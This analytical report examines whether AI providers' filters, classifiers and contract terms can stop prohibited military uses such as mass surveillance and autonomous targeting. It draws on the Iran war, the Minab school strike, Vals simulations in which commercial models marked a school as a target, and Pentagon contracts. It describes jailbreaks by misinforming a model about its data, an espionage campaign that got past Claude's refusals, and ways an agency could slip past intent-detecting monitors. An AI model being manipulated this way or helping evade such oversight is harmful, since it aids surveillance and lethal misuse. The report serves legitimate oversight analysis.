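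The negotiations also showed this dependence on the customer. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He later wrote that Amodei had said he would consider an exception for an incoming missile attack that could kill millions of Americans. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the company never sought a role in approving operations, and cited a draft clause in which it disclaimed any right to "control or veto" the department's lawful operational decisions. Whichever account is right, the department would have had to report itself, because Anthropic would not have known to expect a call.

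### The Iran war and the Minab school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had six months to phase them out and kept using Claude during the war. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for military planners. In Bloomberg's *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, Manson and Chang reported that US Central Command used Claude and other AI tools in Maven to help generate "points of interest" and speed up its work. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April, an average of about 340 a day.

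Anthropic's rules did not prohibit this use as long as a person decided on each strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Amodei also defended the use, telling Bloomberg that military decision-makers had to keep control of policy and that a stronger American military would deter wars.

Some experts doubt that human approval means much at such a pace. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, warned that approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon project that produced Maven, feared that officers would use the time AI saved them to make more decisions instead of better ones. He also warned that adding Claude to Maven could dilute human judgement.

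The published figures don't show how carefully officers reviewed the targets. A thousand strikes in a day is about 42 an hour, but many officers work at once, and some may have examined the targets days earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, the same number that American forces are said to have struck. If both figures were right and referred to the same targets, officers would have rejected almost none of them. More likely, two reports described one figure differently. Judging the review would require records of how officers handled the suggestions, and Anthropic does not have those records.

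#### The strike on the school

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The Trump administration has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the Pentagon opened an inquiry.

In June, Emily Chang asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the strike, and he answered, "We don't know exactly how these models were used." Stan (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that the Pentagon's targeting platform did contain Claude. Amodei also said that such use would not have violated Anthropic's policies, because the company's principle is that a human makes the final decision, and he thought the military had followed it.

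These two statements are compatible because Anthropic's red line does not forbid Claude to help choose targets and does not cover human error. Even if Claude had put the school on a target list, the use would have stayed within the rules if a person had then approved the strike. But Amodei could not check whether anyone had approved it. He relied on the military's account of its own conduct, and he would have given the same assurance if that account had been wrong or untruthful.

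The Pentagon has not released the results of its inquiry, so the fullest accounts rely on officials who spoke to reporters. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images showed a wall and separate entrances by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to that database. Officials also blamed the rush to finalise targets, cuts to the teams that protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes, the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack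 the school. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault and that the company was not responsible for the underlying data.

If Claude did process the Minab site, it probably received a record that described a military facility. A filter would have had no basis for blocking the request, and neither of Anthropic's red lines would have required it to. Filters usually fail because they lack information that the customer has, such as the origin of a dataset. At Minab, the commanders apparently lacked the correct information too. Even a filter that enforced the red lines perfectly could have let the strike go ahead.

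#### A simulation with the same site

Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, later tested whether commercial models would help autonomous weapons systems identify targets, using simulated battlefields and both real and AI-generated images. These tests are more relevant to Anthropic's second red line than the earlier research on refusals. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others repeatedly identified targets. Refusals were rare, testers could often overcome them, and no classifier blocked a request, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

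In one experiment, Vals gave the models satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. When told the images were real, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials, more often than any other model. The experiment is not evidence about the February strike, and Vals did not establish that any of the tested models contributed to it.

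This case, however, is a clearer test of filters than anything known about the war. Anthropic said the examples were "very clearly against our rules", so its software had let prohibited requests through. The company also said it bans users who make such requests and had begun work on further safeguards.

### Two cases outside the US military

Providers can act when they run the servers, although they do not always notice the problem first. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. A company review published in May 2025 found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry was breaking those terms. In August, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud.

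Microsoft opened a second review after the article. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and, in keeping with its privacy commitments, had not looked at the customer's content. It held the data on its servers but needed journalists to tell it what they were used for. The case mainly concerned stored recordings, so it is weak evidence about language-model filters, but it shows that owning the servers is not enough to detect a prohibited use. Cutting off a customer also does not necessarily end the project, since the Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings elsewhere soon after the first article.

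Anthropic did better against hackers on its own commercial service. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The operators misrepresented their purpose, and Claude carried out most of the work. Anthropic detected the activity through its monitoring in September. It investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, later cited the episode as a sign that Anthropic takes security seriously.

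The campaign clearly broke Anthropic's rules, and the model's refusals did not prevent it. Monitoring detected it only after some of the intrusions had happened. The account comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that it contained too little technical detail for others to check. Still, this is the only case here in which a provider's software found a prohibited use by a state. The software could do so because Anthropic had records of what the users asked and what Claude did for them.

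Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its provider has even less control over it than Anthropic has over Claude Gov. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. Meta's written terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no filter in place to block it.

### The cases side by side

"None reported" in the table means that there is no public account of a filter acting. Classified logs could still contain a refusal or a high risk score.

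| Case | Was the use prohibited? | Did a filter act? | Who discovered the use? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in the Venezuela raid | Apparently not, under the Pentagon's terms | None reported | The Wall Street Journal made it public; Anthropic asked Palantir about it | The question alarmed the Pentagon and became part of its case against Anthropic |
| Claude in Maven during the Iran war | No, if a person approved every strike | None reported | Journalists | Claude stayed in use; by the autumn the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products |
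| The Minab school strike | No, according to Amodei, if Claude was involved at all | None reported | Nobody has publicly established whether Claude was involved | The Pentagon opened an inquiry, which it has not published |
| Unit 8200 and Microsoft | Yes | None reported | Journalists | Microsoft disabled some services |
| The 2025 espionage campaign | Yes | Refusals did not prevent it; monitoring detected it | Anthropic | Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the targets |

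Both cases with a clear breach took place on servers that the provider controlled. Breaches may be easier to establish there, rather than more common, because a company that controls the service can investigate and has the authority to announce what it finds. A similar breach on a classified network might leave no trace that outsiders could examine.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

It is tempting to count the known failures and conclude that filters usually work, or to notice how few successful blocks are on record and conclude the opposite. The public record supports neither conclusion, because it depends on publicity as well as on how well the filters perform. Suppose that people make *A* prohibited requests, that a filter lets a share *r* of them through, and that each use that gets through has a probability *v* of becoming public. The expected number of public cases is

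*A* × *r* × *v*.

A filter that receives 1,000 requests and lets through 2 per cent of them would produce two public cases if one use in ten became public. Given the same number of requests, a filter that lets through 80 per cent would also produce two if only one use in 400 became public. The first filter stops 980 requests and the second stops 200, but the public would see two cases either way. In classified work, outsiders know neither the number of requests nor the chance that a use becomes public.

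That chance also depends on the kind of use. The Minab strike killed children in a building that anyone could photograph, and more than two dozen current and former officials then spoke to Bloomberg. A search through Americans' location records would leave no visible damage, and the people searched might never learn of it. The lack of a public case in which the Pentagon used Claude for mass surveillance therefore cannot show that a filter prevented one, and is equally consistent with the Pentagon never having tried.

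Successful blocks are even less likely to become public, because a user whose prohibited request fails will probably keep quiet about it. Users whose legitimate requests fail have a reason to complain, which is how the courts learned of the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and in intelligence work. Court records and news reports therefore contain more false refusals than correct ones, even if the model makes fewer false refusals overall. Providers can publish the campaigns they catch, as Anthropic did in 2025, but they cannot count the ones they miss.

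Measuring the filters' failure rate would require a random sample of requests, including those no filter flagged, and investigators with enough access to find out what each answer was for. The risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor would help investigators choose which requests to examine more closely, but they would still have to examine many prompts with low scores. Only the government could give investigators access to those records.

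## Who controls the filters under the Pentagon contracts

Anthropic cannot see or change Claude Gov once it has delivered the model. OpenAI says it kept the ability to do both when it agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its agreement is therefore the best available test of how much a contract can add to a filter. OpenAI has published a few clauses, and a Freedom of Information lawsuit has made some of the rest public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, in which the government blacked out many passages.

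### The powers OpenAI kept

The table separates what each main term of the agreement could prevent from what it could only bring to light.

| Term | Could prevent | Could only detect | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion over the safety layer | Requests whose wording reveals a prohibited use, if OpenAI chooses to block them | Requests that OpenAI chooses only to flag | Which filters run, and whether the Pentagon can object to them |
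| Cloud-only deployment | Running the model inside a drone or missile | Unusual patterns across many requests | Which other systems receive the model's answers |
| Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates | Requests and answers that a classifier recognises in time | Those it recognises later | Whether the classifiers can block, and who gets the alerts |
| Cleared OpenAI staff | Uses that staff hear of beforehand and can stop | Uses they notice afterwards | What they may see and whom they may tell |
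| Limits on surveillance and weapons | Uses the Pentagon gives up because it honours the contract | Nothing without other evidence | Most of the surrounding text |
| Termination | Further use after a breach | Nothing | How OpenAI would prove a breach and how fast it could cut off access |

OpenAI has discretion over the safety layer, but the published clauses do not oblige it to use that discretion strictly. OpenAI promised not to supply models without safety training and said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, but it did not explain which safeguards are key. In a statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its "commercial model behavior standards" are meant to prevent help with mass domestic surveillance. For its government work, it referred to the three red lines. The statement does not establish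 whether its military models also follow the commercial standards.

Two of the terms can conflict. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI controls software that may block some of those purposes. Suppose a classifier stops an analysis that government lawyers have approved. If OpenAI's discretion prevails, the company has much the same veto that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. Otherwise, OpenAI has to unblock whatever the lawyers approve. The published clauses do not settle which term prevails. Altman told employees in March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract, according to a CNBC report cited in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). He was talking about use, not software, but OpenAI would find it difficult to keep blocking something that Hegseth had personally approved.

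OpenAI's cleared staff could learn things that no filter can detect, such as where a dataset came from or whether anyone reads a target list. The contract amendment of 27 February lets the company place engineers at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. The engineers are there to help government employees set up and use the system, which makes it awkward for them to inspect it too. Secrecy rules also limit what they can tell colleagues without clearances. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI wondered whether even a one-star general, who would have more standing than a contractor's engineer, could report an abuse without Hegseth moving him to another post.

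OpenAI's last resort is to terminate the contract. It would first have to discover the breach and then show that the contract forbade the use, which is difficult when the contract permits any lawful use. Termination may not stop the use quickly either. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase out Claude and used it in a war during that time. Before terminating, a company would also consider what happened to Anthropic.

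### What became of the promised safeguards

OpenAI announced the agreement before it had built all of the software. Altman said the company would build technical safeguards to make sure its models behaved as they should, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI signs pact with Pentagon to deploy AI models on classified network*. Tom's Hardware (2026) understood that the two sides had also not yet signed a formal contract. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), citing Axios, reported on 3 March that the revised version was still unsigned.

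The Intercept, however, reports that OpenAI signed an amendment on 27 February, and the document it obtained has that date. The accounts may concern different documents. OpenAI did not publish its additional surveillance wording until 2 March, and no signed contract containing it appears to be public.

The best clue to the safeguards is a section of the February amendment headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text. The heading suggests that the parties agreed on some form of oversight, which could mean OpenAI's classifiers, the Pentagon's own checks or periodic review by a committee. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence of a difference because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

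OpenAI has since repeated its written restrictions several times. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company published national security principles on 8 July. OpenAI applied them to its existing Pentagon work and described the three red lines as "contractual restrictions". A spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects them. These statements don't show which classifiers run on the classified network, how often they block a request or whether anyone at OpenAI sees the results. The company publishes test results for its commercial safety layer, including the share of attacks that its models refuse, and could probably publish the same for the military one without describing any mission.

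In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced tools, training and expertise for institutions that oversee government use of AI. The programme cannot give anyone access to the blacked-out section or the classifier's logs, but an oversight body with the right clearances could read the section and ask for the logs. These would be far better evidence than another statement from either party.

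### Cloud-only deployment and autonomous weapons

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, which means running a model on a device in the field, such as a drone, instead of on a remote server. Its agreement covers only cloud deployment, so OpenAI concludes that its models cannot power such weapons.

This is a reasonable argument about weapons that must keep working after they lose contact. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and a drone chasing a moving vehicle cannot wait several seconds for a distant server to reply. Such a drone needs software on board, and a large language model would usually be too big and slow for that job.

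A weapon is autonomous if no human makes the decision to attack, wherever the computer is, so a language model in the cloud could still choose the target. Suppose a program sends the model a list of 30 parked vehicles that sensors have detected. The model takes 20 seconds to choose one, and the program passes the coordinates to a missile without an officer approving the choice. The missile flies for ten minutes, but it needs a connection only just before launch because ordinary guidance steers it after that.

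Existing systems are close to this arrangement. US Central Command reportedly used Claude for "target identification" in the war with Iran, with people approving the strikes. Removing those people would require changing the software around the model, but not moving the model. Vals's simulations, in which commercial models repeatedly marked targets for autonomous weapons, also suggest that a model can be useful to a weapon without running on it.

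A remote model can also contribute to an attack long before it begins. It could write code for a drone's onboard software or draw up the priorities that a group of drones will follow after launch, and the weapons would then operate without it. All four companies' 2025 contracts list "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the Pentagon hoped to refine their models. The term also covers unarmed vehicles and office software, so its use does not prove that anyone planned to build armed systems.

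Cloud deployment helps OpenAI detect prohibited uses more than it helps prevent them. Every request must reach a server where OpenAI says it can run classifiers, so the company could notice a stream of machine-readable target lists and ask which system receives them. To prevent such a use, OpenAI would need control over what the Pentagon connects to the model. A rule that answers may go only to a screen in front of an officer would be a much stronger safeguard than a rule about where the model runs, provided that OpenAI could inspect the connection. Whether the agreement contains such a rule is not public.

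#### The weapons clause

The published clause on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's red line, which rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether. The clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" them only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites material from the International Committee of the Red Cross that describes "appropriate" as a flexible concept without a fixed standard for every situation. The directive therefore does not clearly require an officer to approve each attack. Where approval is not required, a filter that enforced OpenAI's red line would block something the clause allows, and the company's discretion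 would again conflict with the Pentagon's right to lawful use.

OpenAI says later policy changes cannot loosen the agreement, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the parties made it. The clause cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but gives no date for "Department policy", so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the phrase means whatever policy is in force. This could soon matter, as Emil Michael told a Senate hearing in May that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities and lessons from the war with Iran.

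### Whether software could detect intent

The March wording on surveillance has a different weakness. The new clauses bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department also says it understands this to rule out "deliberate" tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with purchased data. The published text doesn't define any of those three activities.

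Intelligence agencies can describe monitoring of Americans as "unintentional" even when a programme predictably sweeps in large numbers of them. Agencies call collection "incidental" when they gather Americans' communications while targeting foreigners, even if they knew in advance that this would happen. The Intercept reports that James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate in 2013 that the National Security Agency did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later showed that it did so routinely.

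Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider building dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases to be surveillance. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral critic, but the published clauses contain no definition of surveillance that would prove him wrong.

Software cannot detect a user's intent from a single request, but it can sometimes infer it from many. Suppose that 5 per cent of searches for foreign targets in a database return an American's record by accident. An analyst who runs 100 searches should get about five such records. If 60 of the searches return Americans' records, accident is not a believable explanation. The system could also warn the analyst that a file seems to contain information about Americans and ask for a reason before continuing, which would make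 it hard for the analyst to claim ignorance later.

Both methods would work better against an analyst than against an agency. The normal rate depends on the database, and an agency could supply one in which half of the records concern Americans. It could also tell its staff what reason to enter. "Foreign intelligence purpose" would be an acceptable answer, and OpenAI could not check it from the request. The answer would prove that the user knew about the Americans, but whether the contract prohibits the use depends on whether the user meant to monitor them.

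OpenAI would not have to judge intent if it blocked all bulk analysis of Americans' private data. This rule would be easier to automate, although the filter would still have to identify whose data it was processing. It would also block work that the Pentagon regards as lawful. Tech Policy Press argues that the government's insistence on "any lawful purpose" implies that it considers some domestic mass surveillance legal.

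OpenAI and the Pentagon have already disagreed about what the law allows. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, wrote in March that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept pointed out that a declassified intelligence report from 2022 describes the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also bought Americans' location data with its lawyers' approval. The March clauses improve on the original text by mentioning purchased data, but a classifier built on Mulligan's reading of the law would flag analyses that the Pentagon's lawyers had cleared years ago.

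Software can enforce one of the March assurances fairly well without judging intent. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. Software can refuse to create accounts for those agencies or to accept connections from their networks. These blocks would not stop an agency from sending its data to a military headquarters that has access. Carson did not believe that the provision was in the contract, partly because it would prevent the models from being used for urgent intelligence work on Iran.

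### The Pentagon's requests for fewer refusals

The Pentagon wants looser filters. Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026). The strategy also treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as their makers intend.

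A provider could satisfy the strategy by changing its contract without changing the model. Hegseth seems to have wanted the models changed too. When he announced that Grok would join the department's AI platform, he criticised models that "won't allow you to fight wars", and a written policy cannot by itself stop a model from answering.

Google and xAI reportedly did remove some restrictions from the models themselves, but Albergotti did not specify which ones, and neither company immediately responded to his questions. The restrictions might have covered mass surveillance, or only questions about ammunition.

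It is also unclear whether the military's version of ChatGPT differs from the public one. Albergotti took them to be the same, while OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described a custom version. That version reached GenAI.mil only on 31 August, under the name ChatGPT Mil. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that it is for unclassified work such as planning and logistics, and that the Pentagon calls it "tailored to warfighter needs". A custom product can use an unchanged model, so the descriptions may all be accurate. Nobody has published a comparison of how often the military and public versions refuse.

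#### "Minimal refusal rates"

The most direct evidence is a contract document that the government released in the lawsuit. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that the document required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". The document was version P00003 of the 2025 prototype contract. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

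OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase is in the final contract. Evans said the document appeared to be an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording and that the department had agreed to remove it. He also said OpenAI had never agreed to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

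The government's handling of the document makes these denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer who represents the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, because the department needed more time to investigate. Days later the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The amendment of 27 February contains the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

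A clerical mistake is possible in a release of several hundred pages, and the lawyer's first answer may have repeated it. The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, but the documents and the lawyer's reversal do not depend on its opinion of the company. It is fairly certain that the Pentagon asked for the phrase, because OpenAI itself says so, but it remains unsettled whether OpenAI ever accepted it. If OpenAI's account is right, a provider can reject such a request and keep the contract.

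The phrase does not specify which requests the Pentagon wanted the models to accept. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thought it probably meant few safeguards or none. It could also be a more innocent request for fewer refusals, since OpenAI's commercial models refused at least 87 per cent of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner's test, and an army might want answers to those questions.

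OpenAI could run a model that almost never refuses behind classifiers that block prohibited requests. It could then truthfully say that it still ran a safety layer, but the classifiers would have to do nearly all the blocking. The denials do not rule this out, because they are about the wording of a contract, not how often the delivered models refuse.

### Google's agreement and Claude Gov

Google's agreement for classified work appears to give the company less control than OpenAI claims to have. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in April that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Fudan University's summary of the report adds that the agreement contains language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. But Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions. These terms resemble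 OpenAI's published clauses but lack the stated right to run a safety layer at the company's discretion.

It is unclear whether Google must adjust its filters when the government asks. Such a duty would matter more than Google's lack of a veto, because the Pentagon could then have a filter relaxed without changing the contract's language on surveillance. Google told Reuters that it provides access to its commercial models through an API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. If Google also runs the servers, it could run classifiers on the traffic. As of September, the government had not released the classified contract.

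Anthropic made the opposite trade with Claude Gov, insisting on firm written limits with no exception for lawful use but giving up nearly all control over the software after delivery. Anthropic said the model refuses less than its commercial versions. OpenAI may have been referring to this when it wrote that other companies had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The criticism is only partly fair, because Claude Gov kept some of its safety training.

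Anthropic had to decide before delivery which refusals to keep. OpenAI says it can keep adjusting its classifiers while the Pentagon uses the models. This should make OpenAI better able than Anthropic to respond to a newly discovered jailbreak, but it also lets the Pentagon ask OpenAI for changes whenever a filter blocks its work.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". It wants several suppliers so that it does not depend on any one of them. Fudan University observes that having several suppliers also weakens each company's power to enforce its own policy.

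### Procurement rules

Federal purchasing rules add some pressure. The Pentagon has issued guidance that applies President Trump's order against "woke AI" to its contracts for language models. Under the guidance, as MeriTalk describes it, models should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should not slant their answers towards an ideological position.

Neither principle forbids refusals, since a model can decline to rank targets without saying anything false or taking a political side. But providers are at risk if officials interpret "ideological" to include refusals. In January a defence official told Albergotti that the department would use only models "free from ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". An official who took that view could treat a refusal to analyse Americans' location data as a violation. The provider would have 15 business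 days to respond to a written notice, and the department could take action under the contract if the provider failed to make a required correction. MeriTalk does not report that the department has used the guidance this way, and the department's units may adapt the model clauses to each purchase.

A more serious limit comes from the D.C. Circuit, which considers it manipulation to train restrictions into a model. The ruling does not order any provider to remove its filters. But under the same reasoning, OpenAI's safety training could become grounds for excluding the company if the Pentagon ever objected to it, whatever discretion the contract grants. The full court could change this if it agrees to rehear the case.

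Depending on a system's risk, the guidance also lets purchasing officials ask for details of its training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards. These details are useful to an honest customer, because commanders should know when a tool is likely to refuse. But an institution that had decided on a prohibited use could consult them to find requests the filters would miss. MeriTalk mentions no duty under the guidance for the department to tell providers how it uses their models.

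## Whether the filters serve prevention or reputation

A filter that stops very little can still be useful to a provider, because it may make employees more willing to accept military work and the public less alarmed. OpenAI has not reported in its announcements how well its filters work on classified networks, so much of the public argument has been about why the company wanted them. Dario Amodei, whose own company had just lost the Pentagon's business, made the harshest accusation about OpenAI's motives.

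### Amodei's memo

Amodei wrote the memo on 27 February, within hours of OpenAI's deal and Hegseth's announcement of the designation, and sent it to more than 2,000 employees. The Information, a technology news site, published it on 4 March. The Decoder quotes him as saying that safety layers of the kind OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon "don't have zero efficacy", but for military uses are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

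Amodei's main technical reason was that a model lacks the context of use. He added that refusals are unreliable and jailbreaks common, and that a jailbreak is often "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". Tests and theory largely support both points, but neither yields a figure of 20 per cent. Amodei called the estimate a "general sense", cited no test and did not explain what the 20 per cent refers to. It could be the share of prohibited requests that a filter blocks, the share of safeguards that have any effect, or a way of saying "not much".

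Amodei also wrote that OpenAI accepted the deal mainly because it "cared about placating employees", whereas Anthropic "actually cared about preventing abuses", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal*. He thought the administration disliked Anthropic for political reasons, including that it had not donated to Trump or offered him "dictator-style praise". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a group that supports Trump. If Amodei was right about the politics, the Pentagon may have accepted safeguards from OpenAI that it would have rejected from Anthropic, so its acceptance would be poor evidence that it expected the filters to be weak.

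Amodei was hardly a neutral judge. He runs OpenAI's closest rival, and he wrote that he wanted to stop OpenAI's account from persuading its own staff, whom he called "sort of a gullible bunch". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that the remark annoyed even people who sympathised with Anthropic, because many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting its red lines. But Amodei knew the subject, and his low estimate was about military uses, not filters in general. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and it had published good results for its own classifiers against chemical weapons.

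#### The apology

The day after the leak, Amodei apologised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) for the tone of the memo, which he had written on a difficult day. He said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was an "out-of-date assessment of the current situation".

Amodei did not identify any claim as false, so it is unclear whether he still believed the estimate. He had good reason to apologise either way, since according to Semafor, the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute until the memo leaked. OpenAI had also revised its contract since he wrote the memo, but the published changes concerned wording and which agencies could use the models, so they gave him no obvious reason to think better of the filters. The apology makes the memo weaker evidence of his settled opinion, but it does not affect his technical reasons,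 which other people can check.

### Palantir's classifier

Amodei wrote that Palantir had offered Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier or similar machine-learning system that would supposedly block certain uses. He said Palantir assumed that Anthropic's problem was "you have some unhappy employees" and that Anthropic needed something to placate them or make what was happening "invisible to them".

Palantir does not appear to have answered this claim publicly. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, discussed the wider dispute with Fortune a week after the leak. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (Mathews, 2026) reports that he would not give details of private conversations but insisted that the Pentagon was not planning to use the models domestically. He favoured limits on how domestic agencies use AI and suggested that technology companies impose these limits on themselves,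 but he supported "wide license" for the Pentagon.

Amodei's account is therefore one side's description of a sales conversation. Palantir plausibly did offer a classifier, since it runs the platform through which the Pentagon mainly used Claude, but Amodei's account of what Palantir thought the classifier was for is his interpretation. The offer is also weak evidence about OpenAI's safety layer, because a person familiar with OpenAI's plans told The Information that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on defence.

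A contractor's classifier could even be better than a provider's. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," and a company that runs the stack can record which database a request draws on and where the answer goes. Palantir would therefore have the information to enforce the red lines, but it would have little incentive to enforce them strictly, because it depends on the Pentagon for a large amount of business and Karp thinks the Pentagon should have wide freedom to use AI.

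### Motive and effect

Albergotti provides independent evidence that OpenAI worried about how its staff would react, reporting that the company spent months considering whether employees would accept ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Those discussions concerned an unclassified platform, and not all staff wanted restrictions. Some thought OpenAI should supply the military so that xAI's Grok would not gain an advantage. Albergotti also pointed out that rivals could use Google's quick acceptance of the Pentagon's terms to recruit employees who oppose military work, so a reputation for restraint has commercial value.

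The timing of the classified deal fits both explanations. On 26 February, Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. According to a source in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, the company's ideas for enforcing them were monitoring that OpenAI could keep improving, researchers with security clearances, and models confined to the cloud. OpenAI was considering technical safeguards, then, before the public backlash against its deal. But employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter the same day urging their executives to resist the Pentagon, so the company already had employees to reassure.

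A company's motives for installing filters don't show how many prohibited requests the filters stop. Filters installed only to protect its reputation can still block such requests. Good intentions don't guarantee that filters work, either. Anthropic opposes autonomous weapons, yet its commercial models repeatedly marked targets in Vals's simulations.

A provider's motive for filtering matters more when the customer complains about blocked requests. Suppose a classifier blocks 50 requests a day and officers say that most of them were legitimate. A provider that mainly wants to reassure its staff could raise the threshold for blocking until the complaints stop, because the staff would still know that a classifier exists. A provider that wants to prevent prohibited uses would first check which of the 50 were blocked by mistake. On a classified network, few employees could tell which the company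 had done.

#### Red lines as signals

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued in *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) that companies' red lines matter only if "enforceable technical and contractual safeguards" support them. Otherwise, it said, they "function primarily as signaling". It added that companies do not yet have mature methods for testing AI in high-stakes national security work.

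Neither company clearly meets this standard, since Anthropic lacked the technical safeguards and OpenAI's published contract clauses are weaker than its red lines. The federation's statement is a short commentary, not a study of either deployment, but it is right that when one kind of safeguard is weak, prevention depends mostly on the other.

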